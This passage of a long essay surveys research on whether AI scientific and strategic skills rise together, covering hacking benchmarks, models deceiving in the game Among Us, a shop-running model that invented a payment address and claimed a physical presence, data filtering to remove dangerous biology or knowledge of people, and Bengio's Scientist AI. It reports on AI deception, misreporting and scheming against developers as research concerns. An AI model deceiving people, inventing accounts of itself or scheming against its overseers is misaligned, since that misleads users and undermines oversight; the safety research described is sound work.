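Choosing the next experiment can be a local decision when someone has specified the question, the available experiments and the measure of success. Adam made such decisions with logic and probabilities, and other laboratories use statistics. Some experiments need preparation, so a good system has to plan a few steps ahead, but it can do this with a model of the laboratory and no knowledge of institutions or opponents.

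Forming hypotheses takes broader knowledge, but not necessarily broader planning. Robin drew on hundreds of papers about cells, drugs and diseases to connect a glaucoma drug with a different eye disease, but a script determined the order of its work. A model that knows a lot about biology and little about human affairs might be able to do the same job, but nobody has tested this because the existing systems all use general-purpose models.

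Deciding which problem deserves years of work, and when to give up on it, is much harder to separate from general competence. It requires comparing unlike goals and predicting what other researchers, funders and patients will want. Getting a discovery into use involves even more people. Before ripasudil could become a treatment for macular degeneration, someone would have to pay for clinical trials, recruit patients and convince regulators, possibly while a competitor tried to do it first. People can keep doing these tasks themselves and leave most of the experimental cycle to narrower systems. This would work best where experiments are cheap and a measurement captures most of what scientists care about.

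No one has yet tested in the laboratory whether a system that directs its own research for months also plans well in unrelated fields. That would be the best laboratory test of the argument that hard science requires strategy. GPT-5's six-month project doesn't qualify because it had a fixed goal and only six rounds. In a proper test, the system would choose its own problem and could change direction in response to the evidence.

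## Whether scientific and strategic skills rise together in general-purpose models

Developers test each new general-purpose model on mathematics, science, programming and often hacking. Scores on these tests mostly rise together from one model to the next, which is rough evidence of a link between scientific and strategic skills. The reason is less clear, as is whether the pattern holds for negotiation and for planning against an opponent, which developers test much less often.

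### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive security work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

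Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. The last row of this table comes from Carlini and colleagues:

| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | Proofs from an American school olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA | Reading figures in biology papers | 58.5% | 79.7% |
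| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 40.0% | 56.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Real programming tasks | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Firefox 147 | Working attacks built from known browser flaws | 2 | 181 |

Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two attacks on Firefox. Every score in the table rose, but by very different amounts. The gain on GPQA was small partly because Opus 4.6 already got few questions wrong. The mathematics result comes from only six olympiad problems, and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models. But the olympiad took place after the newer model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the solutions.

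Yudkowsky's side of the debate would expect this pattern, in which a developer improves a model's reasoning and the model also gains a dangerous skill that the developer did not seek. But the example is less striking than it sounds, because hacking is closely related to programming. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that help the model repair software flaws also help it exploit them. It would be more surprising if a model trained on crystal structures had learned to break into networks.

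It's also unclear which improvement caused the gain in security skill, because coding, reasoning and autonomy all changed between the two models. The training data may also have included security material even if the model was "not explicitly trained" on it, since there is a lot of it on the internet.

Later models continued the pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the June successor led on nearly all the benchmarks the company tried, and that its lead over earlier Claude models grew as tasks got longer. The September version improved at new mathematical and scientific reasoning and was also the company's strongest at hacking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

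Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and computer security, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and goes to vetted users. A chemist who uses Fable gets a scientific assistant that declines to hack, but the underlying model is still able to.

### Independent tests of the hacking ability

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. These puzzles test single skills, so a better test of planning is AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average,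 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

In April, the model failed to complete a second simulated network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and the first network in six of ten.

Completing such an attack takes agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. The model has to explore an unfamiliar network, decide what to try, and build each step on the last. But AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. This gap matters for the title question because a strategist, unlike someone who is only good at long puzzles, has to cope with opposition.

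Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack.

The leap in the second skill was real. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, noticeably weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

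The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

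Even within hacking, two skills that sound almost identical may have advanced at different speeds, which is a reason not to treat one headline score as a measure of strategy.

### Business, negotiation, persuasion and games

Running a business is closer to what people usually mean by strategy. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a vending machine for months in a simulation, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a human who tried it once. But every model failed in some runs. A model would misread a delivery date or forget an order, then begin behaving in irrelevant ways and rarely recover.

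Anthropic also let Claude run a real shop for its staff. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, recounts the results in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Claude sometimes made up a payment address, so it couldn't receive the money. It stocked metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It once told a staff member that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

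These failures happened because the model could not keep a modest plan on track when small things went wrong, not because it lacked knowledge. A model of that generation could do well on exams, explain profit margins and write software to calculate them, and still lack this ability.

Persuasion seems to depend on its own kind of training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Post-training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than increasing model size. If persuasion were simply a by-product of general ability, size should have mattered more. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate,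 whereas scientific training is generally meant to make claims more accurate.

In negotiation, a model's skill can be hard to distinguish from its user's. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. People had chosen those styles, so part of the strategy came from them rather than the model.

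*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested 18 language models in the party game of the same name, in which a hidden impostor tries to avoid exposure by the other players. Models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at spotting deception, though a negotiator or a general needs both skills. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the imbalance.

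These tests measured strategic skills directly and showed that they were uneven. A model could operate a vending machine at a profit in one run and forget its orders in the next, or lie well but be easily fooled. The tests mostly used models that are now one or two generations old, and newer ones may well do better on all of them.

### Extracting one factor from many scores

Looking at skills one at a time makes it easy to pick whichever example suits the argument. Psychologists faced this problem with human intelligence tests and developed factor analysis, which measures how far many scores move together. Here are some invented scores, in per cent:

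| Model | Mathematics | Science | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| **Average** | **50** | **60** | **40** |

The common factor is the average of how far each model scores above or below the mean in mathematics, science and negotiation. Model A is 10, 15 and 20 points below the mean in these areas, so its value is −15. The values for B, C and D are −5, +5 and +15.

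A model's predicted score on a test is the test's average plus the model's factor. For C in negotiation, the prediction is 40 + 5 = 45, and the actual score is 50. The squared distances of all the scores from their test averages add up to 1,700, while the squared prediction errors add up to 200. The factor therefore accounts for 1,500 out of 1,700, or 88% of the variance. With real data, a computer usually gives the tests unequal weights, chosen to make that share as large as possible.

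Studies of real models have found similar figures. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed test results for 1,232 models and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the largest factor accounted for nearly 80%. The next two, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

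Those high percentages describe only the tests included in the two analyses, which were exam questions and similar short tasks. Neither analysis tested bargaining or planning against an opponent. The results show that a model that is good at one kind of exam is usually good at the others, but they can't show whether strategic skill follows the same pattern.

### Shared scale or shared skill

Even if negotiation scores rose with mathematics scores, the two skills might be largely unrelated. Among children, vocabulary rises with shoe size because older children know more words and have bigger feet. For language models, the counterpart of age is the amount of computing power and data used in training. Training a larger model on more text exposes it to more mathematics and more negotiations.

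The invented scores can show how misleading this might be. Across the four models, mathematics and negotiation have a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. Suppose now that B had ten times as much training compute as A, C ten times as much as B, and D ten times as much as C, and that each tenfold increase adds ten points to every test. Compute then explains the whole common factor. Once its effect has been subtracted, the following is left:

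| Model | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −5 |
| B | −5 | +5 |
| C | −5 | +5 |
| D | +5 | −5 |

For a given amount of compute, the models that were better at mathematics were worse at negotiating, with a correlation of −1, although the raw scores for the two skills were positively correlated.

Scale matters for real models. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built the same way at different sizes, the main factor rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between the factor and model size, so size explains only part of the variation. But size is a poor measure of a model's training as a whole. A small model trained for longer on better data can outperform a large one, and developers tend to improve the data for all subjects at once.

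Scientific and strategic skills would rise together in the next general-purpose model whether the link between them is shared scale or shared skill, but the cause matters a great deal for separating them. If the link is shared scale, a developer could spend the same compute on science alone and get a model that is excellent at science but negotiates badly. If the link is shared skill, training on science alone would still produce some strategic competence.

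Researchers can't settle this by looking at Mythos Preview, because Anthropic improved many things at once. To find out, they have to train a single model on one subject and see what else changes.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small general-purpose model, on mathematics alone. They trained one version with reinforcement learning and another with supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate written solutions.

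The training method mattered more than the subject. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other domains, while the model trained by imitation often lost general abilities. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does, whereas imitation shifts it towards someone else's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found signs of this, since imitation changed the models' internal representations much more than reinforcement learning did.

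They also examined more than 20 published models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. Gains in mathematics can therefore spread to other skills, but often don't. The tests covered science questions, programming and planning by agents, so some were relevant to strategy, though none required the model to outwit a person.

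*SPIRAL* (2025) tested transfer in the other direction, from strategy to mathematics. A small Qwen model was trained by playing Kuhn poker, a three-card game with bluffing, against copies of itself. Its mathematics results improved by 8.6%, although the training contained no mathematics problems. The researchers attributed the gain to habits useful in both, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

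This is about the best evidence there is for shared skill, and the idea is plausible. A poker player who asks "what if she holds the king?" reasons in much the same way as a mathematician who splits a proof into cases. If practice at bluffing can improve mathematics, the reverse is probably true to a small extent.

But a Qwen model's gains may not show that it learned anything new. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Models from other families mostly gained nothing from random rewards. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. This could also explain some of the spillover from mathematics and from poker, and the few points that a Qwen model gained from training on protein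 folding.

If spillover mainly brings out existing abilities, it is less of a concern for anyone trying to build a scientific model without strategic skills. A model that had never learned about people would have no strategic skills to bring out. General habits of reasoning would still carry over, and they would help as soon as the model learned some facts about people. How much they would help is unknown, because all these experiments used small models that had already read much of the internet.

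### Where abilities come apart

Researchers call current models *jagged*. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the word for models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They want developers to measure and publish the whole profile of a model's abilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up its own staff's AI research and where the agents' performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for serving models to users.

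The same company's agents did both jobs, and both belong to the same field. A 54-point gap between such closely related technical tasks makes it risky to infer anything about negotiation from a mathematics score. Still, the gap may mean only that serving code is harder. Another model that was good at serving code and bad at monitoring would be stronger evidence that the skills are separate, but the figures include no such comparison.

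The agents also improved quickly. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise may not measure ability alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared more distant fields. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

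METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, plus data on Tesla's self-driving cars:

| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
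| Self-driving | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

The estimates are rough because METR often had only a model's overall score on a benchmark and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. But uncertainty of that size can't explain a fiftyfold difference between domains, and METR still says horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

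This seems to support Ngo's hope that AI would have a strong comparative disadvantage at gaining power, but the disadvantage may not last long. Models can evidently be far better at one skill than at another, even when people need no special talent for the second. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so if the weaker skill doubles every four months, it will reach the stronger skill's current level in a little under two years.

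Computer use has roughly followed that course. In March 2025, it was one of the weakest domains METR examined, based on OSWorld and one other benchmark. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 79.6% on OSWorld, compared with about 72% for people in the study that introduced the benchmark. Three quarters of the early failures on OSWorld involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the weakness was in controlling the mouse rather than in planning.

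Strategy may not catch up as fast as computer use, because most strategic work lacks the thousands of practice tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are well specified and can be graded by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and lack such a clear measure of success. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. TasteVal and EurekaBench found much the same in research, where models did better when told what counted as success.

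On this evidence, scientific and strategic skills rise together in general-purpose models, though strategy lags behind. Much of the link probably comes from shared scale, since developers train these models on many subjects at once, and a smaller part from reasoning habits that are useful across subjects. The size of the lag is unknown. METR observed in 2025 that management, one of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, relies on skills that were mostly missing from the benchmarks it had studied. A developer could therefore track a model's mathematics and programming scores closely and still be surprised by how well it deals with people.

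## Training without knowledge of people or dangerous subjects

General-purpose models learn about people and science together because their training text covers both. A developer who wanted a model to learn only science could try leaving everything else out of its training data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described an ambitious version of this idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that the model's computation involves nothing outside those subjects.

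So far, researchers have tried leaving out only much narrower subjects, such as medicine from a language model's training data or viruses from a DNA model's.

### Why ignorance of people might help

To mislead an engineer about a test result, a system has to predict what the engineer believes, what they will check and what would make them suspicious. A model that had learned only about alloys and equations might still give a wrong answer, but it would have little basis for choosing one the engineer would accept. Hubinger therefore expected that a model without detailed knowledge of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. He also thought that modelling agents, such as humans, makes a network more likely to become agent-like.

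Deception also depends on abilities that have little to do with people. *AI Deception* (2025) lists long-term planning and goal-directedness among the preconditions for deception, alongside persuasion and theory of mind (the ability to infer what others believe and intend). Training a model without knowledge of people should weaken its persuasion and theory of mind, but should affect its planning much less, because it can practise planning on proofs and chemical syntheses.

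Hubinger built on Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*, which gives several reasons for caution about advanced AI that contains models of people. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that much safety research relies on such models. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers try to have AI learn them from what people say and do. Researchers could not use those methods with a STEM AI.

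Oversight meant to keep a model ignorant of people could also teach it about them. If developers keep correcting the model whenever they dislike what they find inside it, training may reward it for anticipating what they will dislike.

### Hubinger's own doubts

Hubinger expected the best possible problem-solver to have goals that put it at odds with humans, even if all its problems were scientific. He hoped that keeping a system ignorant of people would make it easier to stop such goals from forming during training.

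A model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build another model that thinks about forbidden ones. For example, if someone asked it for a better way to design molecules, it might write a learning program, and nothing would confine that program to chemistry. Hubinger suggested that developers could either try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or allow such searches but limit them to the immediate task.

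He was also unsure whether STEM AI could compete. Restricting it to science would rule out many uses, although he thought curing major illnesses or developing nanotechnology might be valuable enough to compensate. But a STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people. It might even speed up development of the technology needed for more powerful AI without improving anyone's ability to control it.

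### Removing dangerous biology from a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether leaving text out of a model's training creates a lasting gap in its knowledge. They wanted language models that knew little about subjects related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages:

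1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. Documents above a chosen threshold were left out.

The second stage used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version skipped it and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

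O'Brien and colleagues measured the gap with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless topics related to the dangerous ones. Each question had four options, but always picking the longest one scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, while their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed.

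The gap also largely survived 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. This is over ten times as much text as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not affect the gap. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. They also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject to the training data, but this did not clearly improve on filtering.

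A more basic limit was that the filtered models could still read and use the removed information when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. The researchers therefore recommend combining the filter with other safeguards.

### Filtering works better on larger models

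Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from models while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Among models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, larger ones filled the gap less easily, although they might be expected to be better at piecing together what the filter missed.

The main improvement was to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can hide just the part about disease.

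The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects were unaffected.

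The models could still distinguish medical text from other text, and Rathi and Radford could train them to refuse medical questions. This is encouraging for STEM AI, because a model with little knowledge of people might still recognise questions about them and decline to answer.

But the largest of these models was tiny by the standards of 2026. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Errors in labelling the text also made the filter substantially less effective.

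### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a DNA model developed by Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California. It predicts the next letter in a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2 learned from 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code and more than 128,000 genomes. Its developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in the training data but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants.

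Evo 2 remained strong in other areas, predicting with over 90% accuracy which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmless and which may cause disease. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the exclusion also made it worse at modelling these viruses' sequences. When researchers asked it to generate the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

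To measure the effect of such an exclusion properly, researchers need two models that differ only in their training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained pairs of this kind on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. One test compared their predictions about mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 means that the model ranked the mutations perfectly:

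| Gain from the smallest to the largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all proteins | +0.196 | about +0.23 |
| Trained without viral proteins | +0.071 | about +0.23 |

The filtered models got almost the full benefit of scale on ordinary proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while some other families were almost unaffected. A modest amount of further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance.

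Evo 2 is a capable model trained only on scientific data, with no text about people. But that training also leaves it unable to answer questions in words or process a paper, so it is closer to AlphaFold than to the broad scientific problem-solver Hubinger had in mind.

### Removing facts and removing skills

These experiments mostly removed facts. A fact such as the dose of a particular drug appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has read none of them can't easily work it out. A skill is harder to remove because many kinds of text can teach it. Novels, chess commentary and the biology of predators and prey, for instance, can all help a model learn to estimate how a rival will respond, so removing any one of these sources would leave the others.

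The protein experiments give a small example of this difference. In the larger models, leaving viral proteins out of training hurt predictions of how well a mutated virus would function more than it hurt predictions of whether its proteins would stay stable. Viral proteins hold together through the same chemistry as other proteins, so a model can learn much about stability from bacterial and human proteins, but it has fewer other sources for learning what makes a virus successful.

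Filters are designed to remove facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter detects text about medicine, when ideally it would detect text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of that text may not look medical. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a five-tier scheme that would restrict access to some data about dangerous viruses. They assume that data mainly gives a model abilities closely related to the data's contents, and say they would have to revise the scheme if models turned out to generalise more widely.

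O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar limit to explain why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text worked less well than their own filter. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A tendency differs from a skill, since a model may be able to do something it rarely does, but neither is confined to a few documents.

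General strategic competence is mostly skill. Scientific problems would teach a model parts of it, such as how to allocate resources and change plans, because chemists run out of materials and proofs reach dead ends. But a STEM AI would lack an accurate picture of people and institutions, so it would not have strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, at least at first.

A user could then supply the missing knowledge without meaning to. Suppose a company asks a STEM AI to plan the production of a new battery and supplies its contracts, its emails and a description of its competitors. The filtered models could use information in the prompt, which suggests that this system could use some of that material. But those models only had to find an answer in a short summary, and turning a pile of emails into a plan that works against a competitor is much harder. Researchers could test this by training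 a model on science alone, giving it a textbook on negotiation, and comparing it with a general model of the same size. No one appears to have done this.

A narrower filter might be more practical. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor AI systems from the training data, which could make it harder for a model to scheme against its developers. They expect their results to carry over to this case but did not test it.

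### How much scientific text reveals about people

A model trained only on scientific and technical writing would still learn about people. Papers list their authors, funders and conflicts of interest. Clinical trials use placebos because patients' expectations affect how they feel, and hide who received which treatment because researchers can fool themselves. Engineering manuals describe how users ignore warnings. Computer security is largely about defending against attackers, and machine learning papers explain how people train and test such models.

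Developers could exclude medicine, psychology, economics and computer science from training, but the model would then be less useful for much of the research that people want help with. The remaining problems would still contain clues about people, since the choice of problems reflects what humans need and can build.

Even a small amount of text that gets past a filter may teach a model about the excluded subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Suppose that a tenth of a 10-trillion-token corpus contained some information about people. A filter that caught 99% of that text would still miss 10 billion tokens, more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

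The safest training data would contain no prose, only things like DNA sequences, crystal structures and formal proofs. AlphaProof shows that a system can get far by searching for proofs in a formal language, though its network first trained on some ordinary text. A model trained without prose would miss most of what scientists have written down, including their reasons for trying one approach and abandoning another.

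### What a science-only corpus would cost

No published model trained on science alone comes close to the general-purpose models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Meta's Galactica (2022) was an early attempt at a language model trained mainly on scientific papers and reference works, but it is far weaker than current systems. *SciReasoner* (2025) learned from 206 billion tokens of scientific text and sequences and covers up to 103 tasks, from predicting properties to designing molecules. That breadth makes it a better guide than Evo 2 to what STEM AI might look like. But it also processes ordinary language and learned from 40 million written instructions, so its developers were not trying to exclude knowledge of people.

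Some evidence suggests that general text helps with science. In *TheBioCollection* (2026), further training on general scientific and web text raised a model's overall biology score from 0.223 to 0.385, before its developers added their specialised biological data. On questions that combine several areas of biology, the specialised data then raised the score only from 0.493 to 0.507. However, the scientific part of the general text may account for most of its benefit.

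*Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) found that a scientific model did best when it started from the weights of a general-purpose language model instead of random numbers. But adding more general text during its later training made it steadily worse at designing molecules that bind to proteins, at all three sizes tested. The largest had only 3 billion weights, and a network that small may lack room for both subjects. On this evidence, a developer who wants the best scientific model would do best to start from a general one and then specialise, but the resulting model would have learned about people before it learned to design molecules.

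The harm filtering does to a model's other abilities also depends on how much data it removes. O'Brien and colleagues discarded 8% or 9% of their documents without noticeable harm. When Rathi and Radford filtered more aggressively, performance fell in all areas. A filter for everything about people would have to remove far more of the internet than a filter for dangerous biology.

Developers might save money by training one model with removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that confines chosen subjects to separate modules so that a developer can serve versions with or without them. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the data, and the effect again grew with size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a related method to confine biology to removable weights in models trained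 on Wikipedia. Both methods require developers to decide which text belongs to which subject, which is feasible for virology but harder for knowledge of people, because almost everything people write contains some of it.

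## Scientist AI: a proposal for a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed a system that would learn as much as possible about everything, including how people deceive each other, but have no goals of its own. This is almost the opposite of data filtering, which aims to keep a model ignorant of people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would answer questions with probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

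AlphaFold already makes predictions without pursuing goals, but only about molecules. Bengio wants Scientist AI to cover the rest of science too, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to build it.

### Averaging over theories

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the data. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories.

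A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length)

The length is in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. For a question *X*, the probability of an answer *Y* is

P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, theory)

where the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose engineers ask whether a part made of a new alloy will crack within a year. Theory A blames impurities and theory B blames heat. A is one bit shorter, so it starts with twice the weight of B. If A gave the results of earlier tests a probability of 0.35 and B gave them 0.30, the weights are in the ratio 2 × 0.35 to 1 × 0.30, which makes them 0.7 and 0.3. If A predicts a crack with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, the answer is

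0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

A system that relied on A alone would answer 0.9.

Averaging matters most for unlikely disasters. If theory A implied a 0.01 chance of a fatal accident and theory B implied a 0.5 chance, the weighted average would be about 0.16, sixteen times the figure from A, the leading theory. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary training often lets a network settle on one explanation even when an equally good one predicts harm.

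Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both the weights and the average. The proposal relies on GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to generate things in proportion to a score, which here is a theory's weight. The world model could then generate as many examples as the inference machine needs for training. Go illustrates why this might work. Its rules fit on one page, but playing well takes a large network, and much of AlphaGo's training used games it generated itself. Similarly, the laws of physics are short, but working out what they imply for a large molecule takes a lot of computation.

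If this is right, more computing power would bring the system's answers closer to the correct average, even without new data. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

### Learning from text without imitating it

Most of what people know is in text, and people write text for a purpose. A language model that learns to continue a liar's sentences learns something about how to lie. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes LawZero's remedy, called contextualization. Before training, a program would rewrite "the Earth is flat" as "this person wrote on this date that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. Training on many flat-Earth posts would then teach the system about the people who write them, without necessarily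 leading it to treat their claim as true. The system would estimate from all the evidence whether the claim itself is true.

According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results would enter the data as facts. Everything else would enter as a record of what someone said.

That is a sensible default, because a table of invented measurements looks much like a table of real ones. But LawZero has published only the requirements that a method for sorting text in this way must meet, not a complete method.

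### Which parts of agency the design removes

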